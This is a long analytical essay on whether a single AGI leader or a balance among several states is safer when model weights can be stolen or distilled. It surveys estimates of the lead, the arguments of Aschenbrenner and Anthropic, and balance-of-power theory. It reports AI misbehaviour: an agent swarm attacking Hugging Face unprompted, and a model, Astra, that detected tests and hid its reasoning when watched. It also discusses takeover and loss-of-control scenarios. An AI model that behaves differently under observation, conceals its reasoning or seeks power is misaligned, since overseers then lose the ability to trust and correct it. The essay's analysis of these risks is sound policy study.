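# Is it safer for one state to lead in AGI or for several to stay level, if model weights can be stolen?

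## The choice between one leader and several, and why theft matters to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, are trying to build it, and writers on AI governance disagree about whether the world would be safer with one clear leader or with level rivals. Suppose one state builds AGI eight months before its nearest rival could. It could use those months to make its systems safe, to make itself too strong to challenge, or both. But its AGI is stored as files on its servers, and if the rival's spies copy them, most of the eight-month lead may be gone within weeks. Anyone who favors either arrangement therefore has to consider that a leader may be unable to prevent its model from being stolen.

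### One winner or a balance

A lead here means the number of months the second state would need to reach the first state's present capability. The effective lead is what remains after accounting for theft and copying. A long effective lead may end in a single-winner (or unipolar) outcome, where one state or bloc holds AI that no rival can match or resist. In a balanced (or multipolar) outcome, two or more rival states hold comparable advanced AI.

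An eight-month lead in fighter aircraft does not let a state dominate the world. People expect more of a lead in AI because AGI could do AI research. The leader's systems would speed up work on their own successors, so a lead of months could grow until the leader had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work, while its rivals had only AGI. The leader's economic and technological superiority would then become military superiority. This end point is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 in terms of "complete world domination".

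In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant for the sake of argument that AGI would confer such an advantage, but later question it. They also define AGI more strictly, as AI at the level of the most competent humans in every domain. If AGI does not let its owner dominate everyone else, the states that come second can catch up in time or resist together. States then have much less reason to fear a rival's lead, and so less reason to want their own.

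### A file rather than a warhead

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a trillion of them. Even so, a model's weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

Someone who steals model weights copies them, so the owner keeps the original and can go on using it. Unlike the loss of a warhead, the theft may go unnoticed for months, or forever. It gives the follower AGI without taking it from the leader, so the world has two holders instead of one. The thief can also make more copies and give one to an ally or put one on the internet.

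In other respects the copy is less useful than a stolen weapon. It needs chips to run, and a state that can run only a few instances of an AGI gains much less than one that can run millions. The copy also lacks any improvements the leader makes after finishing it. If the leader finished the model two months before the theft and has kept working since, the theft cuts the eight-month gap in the example to about two months. Whether the gap stays at two months depends on the thief's own chips and researchers.

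### Four ways a lead leaks

Weight theft is the most abrupt way to lose a lead, but rivals can also catch up gradually, and most of what analysts say about China's reliance on American AI concerns the gradual ways. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls this reliance "drafting", after the way a cyclist riding behind the leader meets less wind and keeps pace with less effort.

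Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training or research more efficient. Spies can steal them, but employees also take them to new jobs, and ChinaTalk mentions ideas leaking from San Francisco house parties. Someone who obtains a method still has to pay for the training run, so the gain comes more slowly than with stolen weights. Unlike stolen weights, though, a good method helps with every later model.

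Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it requires no break-in. 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice and research on AI risk, explains that a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model, records the answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

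The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk treats this as the best estimate available, though it calls the evidence scarce. American companies have since begun to hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a cut of 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvest, but it also expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. When a model is used for programming, many of its actions happen on the customer's own machine, and a copier can train on those actions without seeing any of the reasoning.

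Weights can also spread without theft, because some developers publish them for anyone to download, as most Chinese companies do with their best models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from the British government's AI Security Institute, stresses that such a release cannot be undone. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor what they do or cut them off.

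Distillation works only on a model that its owner lets others use. A state that kept its AGI to itself would prevent both distillation and open release, but others might still copy the weights or learn the methods. Theft therefore probably matters more for AGI than the record of the past two years suggests, because that record mostly covers models sold to the public.

### Safer from what?

"Safer" can refer to at least four dangers, and a remedy for one may feed another.

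Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Developers may build an AGI with goals they did not intend, and it might gather power and resources because those are useful for almost any goal. Each state that rushes to build AGI on its own adds another chance of this mistake, which is a reason to want few builders and to want them to take their time.

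Great-power war could start before anyone has AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if governments believe AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage, they have an incentive to launch a preventive attack on a rival before it gains that advantage. The incentive is strongest where the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. A long lead may therefore provoke other states even as it protects the leader.

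Power concentration is the danger that a small group uses its control of advanced AI to escape the checks on its power. In this case the AI does what its owners want, and the danger comes from the owners. The group could equally be a foreign dictatorship, which most writers who worry about this have in mind, or the government or a company's management in the country they hoped would win.

Misuse by others is the risk that criminals, terrorists or small states get hold of a capable model and use it for cyberattacks or weapons. The risk grows as more people have copies, and it is greatest when a model is openly released.

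Two people who agree on every fact about AI may still give opposite answers because they rank the dangers differently. A single leader looks best to someone who fears misuse most, while a balance among several states looks best to someone who fears concentrated power most. It is disputed which arrangement better prevents loss of control and war, since a lead can buy time for safety work but can also tempt a rival to strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list two slower dangers: a series of social disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems that obey each individual instruction. Competition drives the handover, so that danger is somewhat of a reason against keeping several states level.

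The answer also depends on whose safety is at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly ask whether racing serves a state's own interest, which they treat separately from whether one state's victory would be better for the world. A lead could be good for the state that holds it but bad for everyone else. Theft complicates both questions because it shifts the world from one leader towards several without any government having judged this wise, and because it gives a model, including its flaws, to people who did not build it.

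### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates measure how long ago the best American models scored what the best Chinese models score today. The lead as defined above is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as quickly as the leader did.

Epoch AI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both compare the two countries directly. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of capability, with data that go back to 2023, while CAISI uses its own set of tests. Other studies compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. AISI did this for hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results of the same kind. The figure most common in politics comes from David Sacks, the White House's former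 "AI czar", cited in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | US and Chinese models, general index | data from 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, five domains | May 2026 | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models, general index | May 2026 | 4 on average |
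| David Sacks, in Axios | US and China, no stated measure | June 2026 | 6 to 9 |
| AISI | open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | US and Chinese models, dozens of tests | late 2026 | about 6.5 |
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's four months measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, although people often use it as the gap between the countries. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones American, so China's best model cannot have been much more than four months behind America's on Epoch's index in early 2026.

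The choice of tests explains much of the spread. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that the public cannot see, found the same model on a par with GPT-5, then eight months old. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies with the skill tested. In AISI's study, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short hacking tasks and by nearly seven on long simulated attacks. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two American models had made in April 2026. A later joint British and American test gives some reason for that caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails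 frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the strongest open model yet, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was still far behind on offensive cyber tasks.

Observers also disagree about the trend. On October 5, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3 percent behind, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. That is the gap between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single test, LiveBench, and it is a poor measure of how many months behind the Chinese models are. Some weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months, as Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies acted against distillation. It cited a different index, on which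 the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

A fair estimate of America's lead over China in general ability is six to nine months, but that counts only released models. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for longer than Chinese companies do. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might also have very good private models. A spy would most want the unreleased models, so a theft could close a larger gap than the one between released models.

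There is no agreement on whether such a lead is large or small. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to slow down. Nobody seemed to know, and the policies she looked at implied only that a larger lead is better.

### Whose lead it is

The models behind the "US lead" belong to companies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts several organisations near the frontier in each country. When Kimi K3 dropped to ninth place, the new models above it came from four competing American companies. A government that wanted to use its country's lead to move more cautiously would have to slow all of its leading companies at once.

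Governments have some control over AI companies. In January 2026 the US government approved the sale of a top American chip to China, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it. In June the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release two of its models. But companies' interests can easily differ from their governments'. The Chinese company Tencent rents top-grade chips from the American company Oracle, and Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, has pressed for permission to sell more of them to China. If a private laboratory develops AGI, its government's lead may be only nominal, because the government does not control the model and did not design its security.

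## The case for a long lead by a democratic state

The best-known argument for a single leader comes from people who expect AGI soon and fear it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. The same year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, then share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it or stopped competing. Anthropic's current case is set out in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic all want the United States and its allies to be well ahead of China when AI becomes powerful enough to change the economy and warfare.

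### Why it would matter who wins

Aschenbrenner illustrates the military stakes with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would do decades of military research in a few years. If AI systems improved their successors fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

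Aschenbrenner argues that China's nuclear weapons would not deter an attack if it fell far behind, because superintelligence would defeat the deterrent. Better sensors would find the submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. This is the most speculative part of his case, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow these developments. If even a few warheads could get through, the leader would be far from dominant.

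Anthropic makes a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner. It expects AI to shape the military balance and notes that a government can deploy a new software capability within weeks. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone else had one. But Anthropic expects the contest to continue and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won. If Aschenbrenner is right, one theft at the wrong moment could decide the outcome, whereas in a continuing contest it would set the leader back by some months that it might later regain.

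Who wins matters partly because some possible winners are dangerous. Dictators have always needed people to do their policing, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit, and cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner goes further, arguing that a ruler with robot police, robot soldiers and near-perfect lie detection would have no coup or uprising to fear, so the regime might last forever. He says he does not know what the right values are and wants a world that can still correct its mistakes, so his argument doesn't depend on American values being superior. It is also a reason to fear any government that escapes its checks, including an American one.

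### Time to be careful

The arguments above support winning by any margin, even a day, but the reason to want a long lead is the risk of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner expects a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can easily check them. A careful developer might need to stop for six months during that period, or to move much of its computing power from making systems more capable to making them safe. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A state two years ahead could do this and still be ahead. With a lead of two months, he thinks, the United States would almost certainly race on for fear that China would get to superintelligence first.

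Anthropic describes the same pressure, saying that if Chinese companies are close behind, companies in both countries will release products sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers are already less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American companies lead, but they are not evidence that a close race causes carelessness, since the Chinese companies may have had other reasons for testing so little. Researchers mostly study that question with formal models of races.

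Aschenbrenner also expects a long lead to help the leader bargain. He doubts an early treaty would hold, because each side would be tempted to cheat if falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He would have the United States wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He models this on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which states got help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

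But China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a state that was about to become strong enough to break it. Aschenbrenner expects huge incentives for a first strike at this stage, and he intends the offer partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. Early reactions from China are not encouraging. When Amodei called in September 2026 for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to uphold American hegemony, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Still, the White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, when the American lead was perhaps six to nine months, so modest cooperation does not seem to require a long lead.

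### Twelve to twenty-four months

Anthropic puts a number on the lead it wants: 12 to 24 months by 2028. It describes that year in two versions.

In the first scenario, the US government has tightened its controls on chips and stopped most distillation. Every company at the frontier is American, and China doesn't have models similar to their 2028 releases until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to write the rules for AI and to repair their own software before Chinese hackers have equally good tools. Talented researchers move to where the best models are, other countries want to buy American AI, and the Chinese government has more reason to cooperate.

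In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or widened them. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and army. Its hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centers across much of the developing world, where cheap models that are almost as good win customers and give Beijing influence. The United States still has the best models, with a lead about the size of today's, yet Anthropic counts this scenario as a failure.

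Anthropic thinks the longer lead is achievable because China is short of chips. It says Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The estimates that ChinaTalk collected partly support the target, since they put China 13 to 14 months behind if it could no longer draw on American progress. But that is the bottom of Anthropic's range, and it assumes that the United States stops practically all copying. To reach 24 months, the United States would probably also have to widen the gap in chips.

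Anthropic asks the US government to close the gaps in its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, act against distillation, and promote exports of American AI. These policies would not stop a spy from copying the weights. They would also be good for Anthropic's business, which is no objection to its argument but is worth knowing.

### A lead that a thief could end

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a state cannot have a lead without security. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before its owner starts using it to develop its successors. China could use the copy immediately, even if it had been far behind. It might also take fewer precautions, so a theft that only brought it level could let it reach superintelligence first. The United States would then have to hurry too, and would lose the time it had meant to spend on safety.

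Protection on this scale takes years to build, so a government that starts late must either continue development, knowing that China will probably get the model, or wait until the security is ready and risk losing its lead. In the short run, Aschenbrenner worries even more about algorithmic secrets. He thinks that by the time of AGI, having them could be as useful as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and companies were already letting them leak when he wrote.

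Some people object that strict security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replies that a country is better off working at 90 percent of its speed and keeping the results than working at full speed and having everything stolen. But a single company that slows down by 10 percent loses customers to other American companies, while most of the benefit of better security goes to the country, so he doubts that companies will do enough by themselves.

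Security also determines how risky a pause is. Suppose a state finishes an AGI and keeps it on its servers for six months while researchers check whether it is safe. Foreign spies get six more months to copy it, and they don't have to wait for the results before using it. A two-year lead therefore allows two years of caution only if the weights stay secret throughout. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is the gap between the two countries' own models, and theft could make the effective lead far shorter.

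Amodei has since addressed the omission in his company's list. According to the summary in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he called in his September essay for stronger security at AI companies and measures against weight theft, alongside controls on chips.

### Whether the leader would slow down

Even if the United States gained a long lead and kept its weights secret, it could use the time to pull further ahead or to make money. The assumption that it wouldn't is the weakest step in the argument, and before 2026 there was little evidence to test it against.

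At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Amodei said that companies could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace" (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). By September he wanted them to slow down anyway, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on making AI systems do what people intend.

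But according to Kumari, Amodei thinks Chinese projects could overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead. A slowdown of a year or two would exceed the six to nine months that the United States seems to have. He expects his measures on chips and theft to widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he also fears that within 6 to 12 months a misbehaving swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is right on both counts, most of the extra lead will come after he most wants to use it.

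According to ChinaTalk, slowing down for a month need not shorten the lead by a month, because Chinese developers learn from American releases. If American companies held back every new model for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less new material to learn from. Cutting the computing power that American companies may use would shorten the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. This reasoning also depends on secure weights, because a spy who copies a model inside the company does not have to wait for its release.

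The companies did slow down a little in 2026. OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more tests. But Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She writes that the testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

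In November, Anthropic put off the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. The delay let it move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, so Anthropic used some of its lead to protect the rest. But Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using new models this way. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the shorter period to investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had gone public that November.

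How much time do such measures buy? Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports estimates from its model of AI progress, all of them very uncertain (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*):

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
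| 14 days' wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The first row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Research continues while the big training run is on hold.

Both companies were willing to slow down even though their country's lead was fairly short, which is better than one would expect from Amodei's remark at Davos. OpenAI slowed down after an alarming discovery, while Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. But the companies gave up only weeks, and nobody has yet seen a leader give up half a year, which Aschenbrenner's plan may require.

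AI companies' written rules suggest that they are more willing to put safety first when they have a lead. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for developing and releasing more dangerous models, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI has had a similar clause since 2025, which lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without meeting them.

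This is what the argument for a long lead predicts, since companies are more cautious when competition allows it. But the competitor in these clauses can be American. Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest rivals, and if they are level, neither clause is affected by whether China is two months or two years behind. The United States could have an enormous lead while none of its companies felt able to use it to be more cautious. Amodei sees this, and the second step of his plan is for companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He notes that some forms of such an agreement would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.

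President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Yet his administration has held back from some measures that could protect the American lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that it has avoided harsher action against chip smuggling and held off on sanctioning Chinese companies found to have carried out systematic distillation. One worry is that Beijing might restrict exports of rare earths, which American industry needs for missiles and drones. Another president might decide differently, but anyone who wants the United States to lead because it would use the time well has to account for governments like this one.

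### Does the story of a race make stopping harder?

Critics of the long lead think the case for it helps produce this refusal. People who have heard for years that China must not win will not easily accept that their own side should stand still for six months. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". David Sacks, quoted by Rodriguez in *China's AI runs on American chips*, concluded from his estimate of the American lead that "every month counts". In September, Amodei's opponents used his own premise, that America must stay ahead, against him. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump on that ground.

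The goal is also vague. In his September essay, Amodei calls for a lead "as large as possible", and a politician who takes this literally will never think there is any lead to spare. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

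Defenders of the long lead reply that the pressure comes from having a real rival, not from the story a government tells its voters, and that a government will find it harder to stop with a two-month lead than with a two-year one. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on the need for ways to slow automated AI research. The letter, reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In his second essay on pacing, published in November, Amodei also tried to use the lead as an argument for caution. As summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

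Both sides can be right, because a longer lead makes a pause less risky, while the campaign for a longer lead makes it harder to win support for a pause. Nobody has measured either effect. But Trump said that the United States was ahead and gave this as a reason to keep going, so another year of lead alone seems unlikely to have changed his mind. A government that planned to use its lead for a pause could say in advance how many months it would give up and what it would want to know before resuming. Anthropic's waiting period is a very small promise of this kind.

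Even the longest achievable lead may be too short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to get an agreement with China. He would have the United States continue only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The 24 months at the top of Anthropic's range would cover the year or two Amodei asks for, but not the time Lifland thinks is necessary.

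## The case for a balance among several powers

The safety of a long lead depends on the state that holds it. People who prefer a balance don't want to depend on the good intentions of any one state or AI. They also have less reason to fear weight theft, because a theft that closes the gap moves the world towards the balance they want.

### Ten friendly AIs in a hundred

In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for a balance, though the powers they consider are AI systems, not states. They assume that these systems plan ahead, seek power and pursue their own goals without human control, and ask whether people would be safer with one such system or with many.

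Suppose each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good future. If a hundred AGIs survive, about ten of them will probably share humanity's values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that people are more likely to survive with ten powerful allies among a hundred AGIs than with a 10 percent chance that the only AGI is friendly.

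People might keep some influence even if very few of the AIs were friendly. Small states often get more of what they want by joining coalitions, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity could do the same among competing AIs. But a coalition has no reason to listen to a member that contributes nothing, so people would need to keep control of something the AIs wanted and could not easily take, such as power plants or chip factories.

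The argument holds only if lasting conflict between the AIs is unlikely. If the AIs fought long wars that none of them won, humanity could die as a bystander. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars are likely enough, it would be safer to gamble on a single AGI. They don't estimate how likely the wars are, and they call their preference for a balance tentative.

The argument also depends on the AIs being different. If two rival states build AGIs separately, and each has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is. If the second state steals the first state's model instead, the chance stays at 10 percent, because both have the same model. The thief could retrain its copy, but the copy would start with the same flaws. Theft can therefore produce a balance between states without the variety of AIs that this argument relies on. Even AIs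 from different developers may all fail in the same way if the developers use the same methods.

### Whether a balance would form

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also built a simple model of when one AGI defeats the rest. It has three quantities that matter: the lag between the first AGI and the second, the time the first needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the time the second needs to prepare a defense against it. The first AGI wins if

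attack time < lag + defense time.

How quickly AGIs develop drops out of the model, because it delays both sides equally.

Suppose an attack takes six days to prepare and a defense takes three. If the second AGI arrives 60 days after the first, the first can strike before the second exists. If theft cuts that lag to one day, the second AGI has its defense ready on day four, and the attack on day six fails. But if the defense takes ten days, the first AGI wins even with no lag. In this model, theft creates a balance only if a defense takes less time to prepare than an attack.

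Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a balance, but their model suggests that the world might not get one without deliberate effort. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has the resources to find a single flaw, the two will probably find different ones, and the attack will work. Defenders do better when both sides have large resources, because they can then find and repair most of the flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it fairly likely that defense takes longer than attack, and also that the lag alone is longer than an attack takes. On their figures, someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days should put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more.

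An AGI that could win might still hold back. In a more detailed version of the model, it compares what it would gain by winning with the harm from a failed attack, such as lost trade or retaliation. It also has less reason to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, since a rival might strike first while the AGI is preparing to attack rather than defend. Having several rivals makes it more cautious, because it would have to defeat all of them. The possibility of theft could have a similar effect, because a leader that couldn't rule out a secret copy of its model in a rival's data center would be less sure of winning, even if nobody had stolen anything.

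### Unchecked power among states

Political scientists were debating whether the world is safer with one dominant power or several long before anyone worried about AGI. The best-known critic of a single power is Kenneth Waltz, who held that states' behavior depends mainly on how power is distributed among them. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, a 2000 article about American dominance, he wrote that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." A dominant state may sincerely want peace and justice, he argued, but it defines them as it likes, and nobody can make it reconsider. His example was Central America, where he saw little American self-restraint over the previous century.

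Aschenbrenner and Anthropic mostly fear what a dictatorship would do with a lead, but Waltz's argument applies equally to the democracy they want to lead instead. He pointed out that America's founders did not trust unchecked power at home, and asked why such power should be less dangerous between states.

Waltz expected other states to respond to a dominant power by arming or forming alliances, as they had against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. He therefore thought a world with one great power was the least durable kind, but he admitted that his theory could not predict when a new balance would form. Building a rival army or alliance takes years. If a state with superintelligence could disarm everyone else in months, the others would respond too late. If they expected this, they would have a reason to act earlier, in the worst case by launching a preventive attack on the leader's AI projects.

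The opposite view is that one dominant power keeps the peace. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. States don't fight over leadership when only the current leader could win. The leader can also calm quarrels between other states, and those states have good reason to side with it because they would lose too much by opposing it. He thought the main threat to this arrangement was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

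The United States was often at war after the Cold War left it as the dominant power. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro counts four wars that it fought against other states after 1989, over Kuwait and Kosovo and in Afghanistan and Iraq. It was at war in 13 of the 22 years he studied. Those 22 years made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the country's time at war. He argues that a dominant state tends to fight weaker ones, and that if it withdraws, they fight each other.

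But Monteiro doesn't dispute that war between great powers is impossible when there is only one. This is the part of Wohlforth's case that matters to someone who mainly fears a war between the United States and China. It doesn't address how dangerous the transition to a single great power would be, with China watching the United States pull ahead.

Neither side of this debate considered anything like a decisive strategic advantage. Monteiro notes that China, Russia and other nuclear powers could deter the United States even at the height of its dominance. He says his theory would no longer apply if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad. A state with superintelligence might be better at preventing wars than the United States was in the 1990s, but it might also be much harder to resist if it abused its power.

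### War and failed bargains

Rivals with comparable AI could fight a terrible war. They would be unsure of each other's strength, their weapons could act faster than people can think, and robot factories might let them go on fighting for years. In that case, the condition for preferring a balance would not be met.

Supporters of a balance can reply that nuclear weapons would still deter both sides. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays published by the research organization RAND in 2025). The attacker could not test such a strike in the real world beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its computers from networks and find other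 ways to deliver a bomb. So even a far richer state with a far better army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to overcome these defenses, and nobody can test whether he or Fearon is right. If Fearon is right, the United States and China will be able to deter each other regardless of who builds AGI first. A lead would then be worth less than Aschenbrenner thinks, and losing it through theft would do less harm.

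Governments would also have to believe this. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, even if they are wrong. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how strong the others are, so a fast, open race might be safer than a slow one. Brundage disagrees, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety. Whoever is right, secret theft makes it harder for states to judge each other's strength.

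Both sides lose something in a war, so rational rivals should usually prefer a deal. Fearon gave two reasons in 1995 why they might not reach one. First, each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and it may gain by bluffing. Second, the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep their promises. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would affect competing AGIs. If the weaker AGI gave up some of its resources to be left alone, the stronger one could accept them and attack later, when it may be even further ahead, so the weaker one has no reason to give them up. Theft would add to the first problem, since a state that had stolen an AGI would probably want to hide that it had one. Its rival would then bargain as if it were still months ahead.

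Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a strong AGI might keep a bargain if it had enough to gain from trade. Their model also has the AGIs meet only once, whereas states deal with each other for decades and can punish a broken promise. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, though neither trusted the other. But each could count the other's missile silos from satellites. A stolen AGI would be harder to detect because it is a file, and a satellite can at best see the data center that might be running it.

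### Competition without end

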